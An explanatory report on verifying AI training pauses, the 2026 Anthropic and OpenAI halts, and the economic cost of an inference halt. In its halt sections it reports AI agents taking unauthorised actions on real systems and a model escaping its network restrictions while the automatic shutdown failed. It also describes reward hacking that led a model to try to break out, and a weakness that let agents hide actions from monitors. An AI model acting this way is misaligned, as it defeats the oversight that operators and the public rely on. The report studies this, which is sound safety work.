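An operator who claims to be serving customers can keep a log and let someone check it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a system, designed to detect theft of a model's weights. The server records every input and output, the exact versions of the model and the code, and the random seed. An isolated second server reruns a random sample of the inputs on a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate any large differences from the recorded outputs.

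If 1% of the logged answers did not come from the declared model, a random sample of just 500 would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The same model can give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and an operator could try to hide small changes within it. The logs may also contain private conversations.

Re-running can't directly distinguish a rollout from a response to a customer, because both are genuine outputs of the model. But if the pause allowed only a fixed list of models with frozen weights, rollouts from reinforcement learning would soon stop matching any model on the list, because the training keeps changing the weights. The same check should expose a model that keeps learning in use. Checking outputs against a fixed list looks like the most promising answer to the rollout problem, although it still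 needs testing against someone who is trying to hide training. It would not detect distillation, because the model that writes the text never changes.

It also covers only the answers in the log. A separate training job on the same chips would leave no entry, so inspectors would still need compute accounting or sensors to find it.

### Inspectors on site

On-site inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, check the cables and read the code. Barnett and colleagues give periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest readiness rating, and monitoring built into the chips their lowest. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip tools to take another two to five years. Until then, more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart stress.

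Governments already accept close monitoring in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

Reading the code would answer many of the questions that sensors leave open. If a program computes gradients and updates weights, it is training, whatever its power draw looks like. But the code and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think a government in an AI race might guard them as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. An operator could also show inspectors one program and run another, so inspectors would still need sensors or re-runs to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran.

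Inspectors can learn things from staff that they can't learn from the machines, such as whether a batch of text is meant for customers or for training the next model. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods until there is much more research and testing.

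Inspectors can only visit data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and located the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no publicly known owner. Governments with legal powers and intelligence agencies should do better. At the sites they miss, a total halt would be no easier to verify than a pause in training.

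## What happened when training or inference was halted in 2026?

In each halt of 2026, a company stopped its own machines, so none of the halts required inspectors. In June, the US government ordered a halt that took two finished Anthropic models offline while training continued. The other halts were voluntary and mainly affected training. OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer and again in September. Anthropic stopped some of its work in August and postponed a pretraining run in November.

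### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

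At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, effective immediately, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. If it had already been checking nationality, the same order would have caused a much smaller halt. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the shutdown as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

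All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the company told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model, though perhaps not the newest one. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

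Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It went back to a list of known US organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders on 26 June, after two weeks of intensive negotiations (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, having spent 19 of its first 22 days offline.

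Before the restart, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks the main model from answering certain requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives these commitments as the reason the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement.

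This inference halt ended partly because Anthropic could still train the classifier. If the government had also stopped all of Anthropic's training, the company would have needed another fix, such as rules that blocked whole categories of questions.

The lasting drawback is that a new classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its earlier classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. When a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of its partners, including those abroad. Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales in either of its statements.

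Whether the halt prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the report. If so, taking Fable 5 offline removed almost nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the opposing argument that, because Anthropic had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous for public release, a reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given anyone much the same abilities.

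These positions are compatible, since the technique in the report seems to have been minor, but on 12 June the government may not have known how much further it could go. Government researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The order looks excessive in hindsight, though two or three days offline while someone checked might still have been reasonable.

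Nobody had an agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model goes offline. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could other people find it?

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first question. The company clearly benefits if recalls are rare, but a strict regulator would probably want to ask the same questions.

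### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had a second reason to pause on 7 August, when it found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra models might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

OpenAI stopped inference first. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 20 July it also temporarily shut down the container service used for training. Containers are computing environments that isolate programs from one another. A model learning to program needs somewhere to run its code, so the shutdown stopped a lot of reinforcement learning without a separate ban.

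OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and many Astra workloads had to wait until they met stricter security rules. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Services such as ChatGPT kept running because the inference OpenAI stopped was in research clusters.

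OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August but didn't answer questions about when it had begun, Shepparton News reported. According to OpenAI's later figures, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models from 20 July to 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. The pause therefore probably fell mainly within those 18 days and ended well before it was announced.

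OpenAI restarted its workloads one at a time. Each needed better isolation from the internet and other systems, and the company attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. OpenAI set a stricter condition for restarting the largest run, requiring more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended, and gave no date for the restart.

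OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gave no total. Forlini cites outside experts who thought investigating the break-in had used $4 million to $15 million of compute. The monitoring continues to use compute, roughly 20% as much as the inference it monitors. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying that this applies to internal research.

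The 20% adds less than that to a whole training run, because only part of the run is inference. In the earlier examples, rollouts took between 25% and 77% of the operations in reinforcement learning. Monitoring at 20% of that share would add between

0.20 × 25% = 5% and 0.20 × 77% ≈ 15%

to the run's total operations. A company could probably absorb that, though it might matter in a close race.

Idle chips could cost much more. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. OpenAI's figures don't include the number of chips affected, and many were soon used for other work.

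How much of that other work was available depended on what OpenAI restricted. After it shut the container service, total compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, because teams working on many models had depended on the service. The rules of 7 August applied only to Astra, and most of the chips Astra stopped using went to other models. So a company that wants to reduce an activity overall may do better to restrict something every project needs than to restrict one model. The sharp fall may have been temporary, though, since OpenAI attributes it partly to teams having to rearrange their work.

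The pause doesn't seem to have slowed research as a whole for long. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Many of those experiments may have been small, and OpenAI had more compute than the year before. A pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models could still have delayed those models while the rest of the research sped up.

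OpenAI also halted inference on a smaller scale, for a single internal model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. Staff with limited access to it noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The public had never used the model, so hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed the halt.

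### Anthropic's summer pause

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for several weeks. This pause must have included 19 August or ended very shortly before it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two kinds of pause that followed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems. The company paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings and scored tasks in which a model practises. Other reinforcement learning continued,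 and customers kept their access to released models.

By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments were still closed, pending human review or better monitoring software. Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It made a separate version for training, designed so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it.

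Anthropic doesn't say what resources the August pause took, but it had diverted people and time to the same problems earlier in the year. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as impossible tasks or ways to score well by cheating.

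Both companies had reasons to stop reinforcement learning in particular. Both identified their training environments as a source of the problem, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A model that earns high scores by cheating in training may learn that ignoring limits is worthwhile.

Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew a model could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the model from before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested behaved nearly as badly. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it shows that they can cause such behaviour but doesn't prove that they caused the summer's incidents. It is still a good reason to repair the environments before training more models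 in them.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions during a training run and reached the public internet. (This was an unauthorised action, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any copying of the model's weights.)

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert arrived within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts applied here, the run continued for about five times as long as allowed.

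Much of the case for any halt assumes that a developer can stop its own model when it wants to. OpenAI took hours to stop one run, even though it knew what was happening, controlled the machines and had recently rebuilt its safeguards. The delay probably did little harm, but it could have mattered a great deal with a more dangerous model or during an attack on something important.

OpenAI later extended the halt to other work on its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which lists training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". This halt went further than the summer pause, which had stopped reinforcement learning on some models and only the riskier kinds of research inference. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the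 decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites, but OpenAI's own report links the pause to the incident of 20 September.

OpenAI's public services continued during the pause. The inference that OpenAI later restarted was internal, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also held its annual developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the pause, which would have been difficult if the products those developers use had been offline. The pause did not cover less capable models, so OpenAI's researchers could presumably keep using them as coding agents.

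The wider halt was short. OpenAI announced it on or just after 25 September and resumed on 1 October, about six days later. Counting from the original incident gives 11 days, though at first only the affected run had stopped. (KSL's report dates the incident to 2 September, apparently a slip for 20 September.)

Before restarting, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the whole system against further attacks. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also barred internet access during frontier training. The testing agents were themselves running models with tools, so OpenAI either used less capable models or made an exception to its own halt. Anyone designing a wider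 inference halt would have to decide whether to allow such testing.

OpenAI will not resume training the model involved. It plans a new run with better alignment methods, so it will lose at least part of the work already done. By comparison, when Anthropic found in February that its Mythos Preview model was learning to cheat, it went back to an earlier snapshot and lost three days of training. Frequent snapshots greatly reduce the training lost in this kind of stop, provided that the developer can tell when the problem began. OpenAI's pause also had an unplanned benefit, because the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

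OpenAI set the conditions for its restart and decided whether it had met them, as it had in the summer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades from the summer pause had proved insufficient. In an external pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined some of OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

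### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its next pretraining run would start in January instead of November. The announcement followed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development.

This was the year's only halt aimed at pretraining. Anthropic could still serve customers, post-train its existing models and use them for its own work, apart from the 14-day wait it had agreed to try for new models. The summer pauses ended when engineers judged particular safeguards ready, while for this run Anthropic announced a new start date.

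The direct downside is that one model starts later. The benefit may also be small, since Lifland's group expected a six-week delay to gain two or three days.

The chips can do other work in the meantime. In the earlier example, the compute for a cancelled 100-day run could generate 3D tokens, where D is the number of tokens the new model would have trained on. Six weeks of the same chips would produce

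3D × 42 ÷ 100 ≈ 1.3D,

which is more text than the planned model's whole training set. Anthropic might use the chips for something else, and some of them might not have been installed yet. But a delay of this kind slows AI development much more if the company also limits what the chips do while they wait.

### The cases compared

| Case | What stopped | What kept running | How long | What had to happen before the restart | Known costs |
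|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All customer use of both models | Anthropic's other models; training | 14 days for selected Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | A new classifier; commitments to the government | More refusals of harmless requests; two weeks or more without Mythos 5 for defenders |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models; some research inference with tools | Public services; smaller training runs; other research | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and much Astra work | Stronger isolation, security tests and wider monitoring | Research delays; monitoring at about 20% of the inference it covers |
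| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; cybersecurity evaluations | Public services; other reinforcement learning | Several weeks; longer for some environments | New classifiers; human review of some environments | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Public services; less capable models | About six days, or 11 from the incident | A confirmed fix, attack tests and no internet access in training | A new training run for the affected model |
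| Anthropic, November | One pretraining run | Public services; post-training; internal use | From November to January | The new start date | A later start for the next model |

Outsiders could verify the June halt far more easily than the training pauses. Anyone with an Anthropic account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available, but the public had to rely on the companies' statements about the training pauses. OpenAI announced its first two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its August pause after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI restarted on 1 October, but this did not become public until 23 October.

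Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify, rather than each deciding for itself. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan also notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. They had reason to look careful, but also to avoid falling so far behind that they lost customers.

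The cases are poor evidence of what a general inference halt would do. The only public models to go offline had been available for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and customers could still use slightly older models. Losing a model that a hospital had built into its records system two years earlier would be more disruptive, especially if every alternative went offline the same day.

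The 2026 halts provide little evidence about long training pauses. During a two-week pause, a company can use its chips for other projects and catch up on repairs. After a year, it might run out of useful work that didn't involve training, or it might find better ways to use its existing models. Competitors also had little time to respond to the voluntary pauses, and none of the halts tested whether a company would keep its word while a rival pulled ahead.

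Finally, the operator cooperated in every halt. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied at once, and OpenAI wanted its own systems to stop. Neither company hid chips or moved the weights abroad. The September run still took two and a half hours to stop, even though everyone responsible for it was cooperating.

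## What would halting inference cost the economy?

A training pause mostly deprives companies of future products, while an inference halt would stop the products they already sell and the work that depends on them. Very roughly, losing all generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) for a month would cost the United States $20 billion to $100 billion. That estimate excludes a possible financial crisis and any accidents the sudden stop might cause.

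OpenAI's sales in the autumn suggest what a company loses when it has no better model to sell. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, describes a newspaper report that OpenAI's sales had stuck at about $50 billion a year for two months. That was about 20% below the company's target, partly because customers disliked the new model. OpenAI was therefore falling about $34 million a day short of its target but still taking in $137 million a day, which an inference halt would also have removed. Part of the shortfall came from competitors with better models, and a pause that covered every company would have held them back too.

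A training pause can also leave chips idle. Idling the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost about $7 million a day, unless their owners used them for inference instead.

### Providers' lost sales

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It took in $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so any estimate of this kind goes out of date quickly. Adding OpenAI's $137 million a day brings the total to about $320 million. The OpenAI figure is less reliable because it comes from anonymous sources and includes a projection. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the company combines subscription income with projected customer usage. The total also leaves out Google, Microsoft,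 xAI and all the Chinese companies.

Lost sales are not the same as the loss to society. They overstate it in one way, because customers keep the money and can spend it on something else, and the provider saves electricity. They understate it in another, because people usually buy a thing when it is worth more to them than its price, and many users of chatbots pay nothing. A better account is

loss to society = (sales − running costs saved) + customers' gain beyond the price + knock-on harm.

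The middle term is probably the largest during a short halt, and it is much harder to measure than sales.

### The work that customers would lose

*AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of executives at American firms, found that AI use is widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Most firms that use AI rent it from outside providers, so they would lose it as soon as those providers stopped and would have no in-house replacement.

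Workers' own reports also suggest that AI use is broad and mostly light. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American AI users, almost half of whom used AI for work. On average, respondents said that about 20% of their work directly involved AI, but half put the share at 10% or less. Other research the paper cites estimates that AI supports between 1% and 7% of working hours across all American workers.

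Those percentages allow a crude estimate of lost output. The American economy produces a little over $80 billion a day. Suppose that without AI, people would get between a quarter and a half less done in the hours when they now use it. The loss would then be between

1% × 25% = 0.25% and 7% × 50% = 3.5%

of output, or $0.2 billion to $2.8 billion a day. The quarter and the half are guesses. The calculation also counts people's hours, so it misses agents that work while nobody is watching.

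Agents have advanced furthest in programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, labels the changes it makes, so researchers can count them. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.8 million such changes by 185,517 people over 13 months on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. At OpenAI, as an earlier section described, the typical researcher would rather lose 40% of the team's staff than the coding agents. Groups like these might get very little done in the first weeks of a halt, which an average for the whole economy would not show.

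### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied interruption happened in 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries who kept their access, and check whether the gap between the two groups changed. (This is called a difference-in-differences design.)

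The most quoted result, that output fell by half, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which used data on more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who belonged to a company or other organisation, the share publishing a new software release on a given day fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2% for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers lost time looking for ways around the ban.

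They have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that the chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or task) fell by about a third. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 made many mistakes that a beginner might not notice, though it may also just have been a distraction.

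A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It covered 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge them. Uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. When access returned, developers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

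The two later studies differ in country and measure as well as length, so they don't prove that the harm grows with time. That would be plausible, though, because a programmer can more easily spend four days than four weeks on work that doesn't need help. The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it presumably lost more.

Both results are poor guides to a general halt in 2026. Italy blocked only ChatGPT, which was four months old and could not work on its own as today's agents do. Claude, Google's Bard and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot stayed available, and anyone with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT.

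### What happens during outages

ChatGPT's unexpected outages give researchers another natural experiment. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major outages during American stock-market hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell roughly 10% below its usual level. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, adds that the drop began about half an hour after an outage started, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies with news that day, and larger among professional investors than amateurs.

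*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that, among retail investors alone, trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3% during AI outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management*, which also uses outages, reports that hedge funds using generative AI earn abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that don't.

These studies show that many investors depended on ChatGPT within months of its launch. They are weaker evidence of what a halt would cost the economy, because an investor can make a postponed trade the next day, and much of one fund's extra return comes at other investors' expense.

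On 3 September 2026, several AI providers had outages at the same time. Claude's problems began at 9:26 a.m. New York time and lasted almost three hours (Cornelißen 2026, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had trouble during the same period, so programmers who relied on coding agents could not easily switch to a competitor. Outside monitoring also detected a shorter rise in failures at Google (Tauschek 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*). Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) remarks that, surprisingly, the world carried on during the outages.

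That is reassuring about a three-hour halt. People could postpone work and catch up later, and the services were mostly unreliable rather than completely down. Many businesses have had practice with such interruptions. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the company Ookla found that four leading AI services had a combined 51 days in the first quarter of 2026 with more than ten times their usual number of complaints, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, though some of those may only reflect its growth, since a service with more users gets more complaints when it fails.

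Four days without language models is already harder. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, worked without the models for four working days. Participants put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They also underestimated how long things would take, and one worked overtime to keep up. But they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and two found that colleagues helped them more than the AI did.

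The diary study probably understates the cost of an unplanned halt. Its participants had volunteered, and one said she would have refused if a programming assignment had been due that week. They also postponed some work until the four days were over. In a halt with no end date, somebody would have to do that work by hand or give it up.

### What users would lose beyond the price

Economists can estimate the benefit that users don't pay for by asking how much money would persuade them to go without. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each person in their survey one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, though half would accept about $11 or less. The average is much higher than the median because a small number of people value AI very highly.

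Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the same team's newest figure, $183 billion a year as of July 2026, or $0.5 billion a day. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

In 2024, revenue captured only a small part of AI's estimated value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of a $97 billion benefit in the United States, against $7 billion in revenue. That ratio of about fourteen to one no longer seems to hold. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell at a combined pace of about $118 billion a year, much of it to businesses. Applying the old ratio to that revenue would produce a benefit of over $1.6 trillion, about nine times the newest survey estimate.

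The survey's estimate could be too high or too low. Respondents didn't have to go through with the bargain, so they may have overstated how much they would need to be paid. But about 12% refused even $500, and the calculation treats $500 as their limit, which makes the total too low. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer service, which would lower the estimate further.

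The survey asked people about losing only their own access, whereas a halt would cut off everyone. One participant in the diary study said "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use AI. If everybody stopped, nobody would fall behind, so part of the $124.50 would disappear. On the other hand, a halt would also remove AI from the companies and public offices each person deals with.

### Adding the layers together

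| Layer | Rough loss per day | What the figure covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' sales | $0.3 billion | Anthropic and OpenAI, worldwide | Leaves out other providers; ignores costs saved |
| Customers' output | $0.2–2.8 billion | United States | Rests on a guess about how much slower people would work |
| Users' benefit beyond the price | $0.5 billion | United States | Rests on answers to a hypothetical offer |
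| Financial losses and accidents | No daily figure | | Depends on how long the halt lasts and how suddenly it starts |

Adding the first row to the second would count some losses twice. If a company pays $1,000 for AI and uses it to produce $3,000 of extra work, a halt takes away the $3,000 of output but saves the company $1,000, for a net loss of $2,000. The provider loses the other $1,000 in revenue. The combined loss is $3,000, which the second row already includes.

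Adding the second and third rows gives $0.7 billion to $3.3 billion a day, or about $20 billion to $100 billion a month. That is around 1% to 4% of American output. This total also includes some double counting, because people value chatbots partly for the help they give at work. It doesn't include losses in the rest of the world.

### Debts and investments

Providers have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, excluding another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

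Other companies can use these commitments to borrow money, even though the commitments are not loans to Anthropic. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre because Anthropic has agreed to rent it for ten years. If a halt leaves Anthropic unable to pay, the developer can't repay its lenders, which might be banks, insurers or pension funds. Even if the contract excuses Anthropic from paying when a government shuts it down, someone further along the chain takes the loss.

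A month's halt would probably not break this chain. Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion in sales, but it raised $81 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were cash, and OpenAI lost its $50 billion of annual sales without cutting costs, the money would last about 16 months.

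An indefinite halt is different, because lenders and shareholders care about future payments and would react on the first day. On 4 December, news that OpenAI's sales had merely stopped growing helped push Nvidia's shares down 8% and those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, down 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had also had a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Adding a fall in share prices to the lost sales in the table would be double counting, since a share price is already an estimate of future profits. The fall does additional damage if it forces investors to sell other assets or makes banks stop lending to healthy businesses.

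Storm argues in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) is already dangerously exposed to AI data centres and software firms. Storm also thinks the AI boom is an unsustainable bubble because AI will raise productivity less than hoped. If so, a halt would bring forward some losses investors would have suffered anyway, and customers would lose less output than they expect. If AI is instead transforming the economy, customers would lose more output, but the debts would be sounder to begin with.

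A long training pause would also hurt investors. Much of the price of AI shares depends on models that nobody has trained yet, so share prices might fall almost as much as in an inference halt. But providers would still have customers and could keep making at least some of their payments.

### Where a sudden stop could do physical harm

Money is a poor measure of some of the losses. A doctor who loses a program that drafts letters can type them. But a hospital that uses AI to pick out urgent brain scans may have fewer radiologists on duty at night because of it. If the model goes offline at 2 am, a patient with a stroke may wait in the queue until morning. The danger comes from the reduced staffing, so a hospital that had only just installed the tool would be safer than one that had relied on it for years.

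A bank that screens payments with AI would have to choose between delaying legitimate payments and letting more fraud through. Traders seem better able to cope, since the stock market kept working through every outage in 2023. But those outages were short and affected only one product.

Software maintenance may be the most widespread problem. When agents have written much of a program, the people responsible for it may never have read the code. If the program fails during a halt, they have to understand the code before they can repair it. A junior developer in the diary study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" after too much copying from a language model. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that most of the software engineers surveyed planned to use language models more, so this dependence is likely to grow.

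Security repairs can't wait for the halt to end, because attackers with downloaded models would keep attacking. The cyber defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could still use other models. If a halt took those away too, the power companies and water systems that such defenders protect would be much more exposed.

### Duration, warning and substitutes

The daily cost of a halt would change over time. In the first hours, people would mostly postpone work. Over the next few weeks, deadlines would pass and the postponed work would be lost. After some months, companies would adapt by hiring people, buying simpler software and relearning old methods, so the daily loss of output should start to fall. But the financial damage would probably be growing by then. Twelve times the monthly estimate, or $240 billion to $1.2 trillion, is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of a year-long halt.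 Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month.

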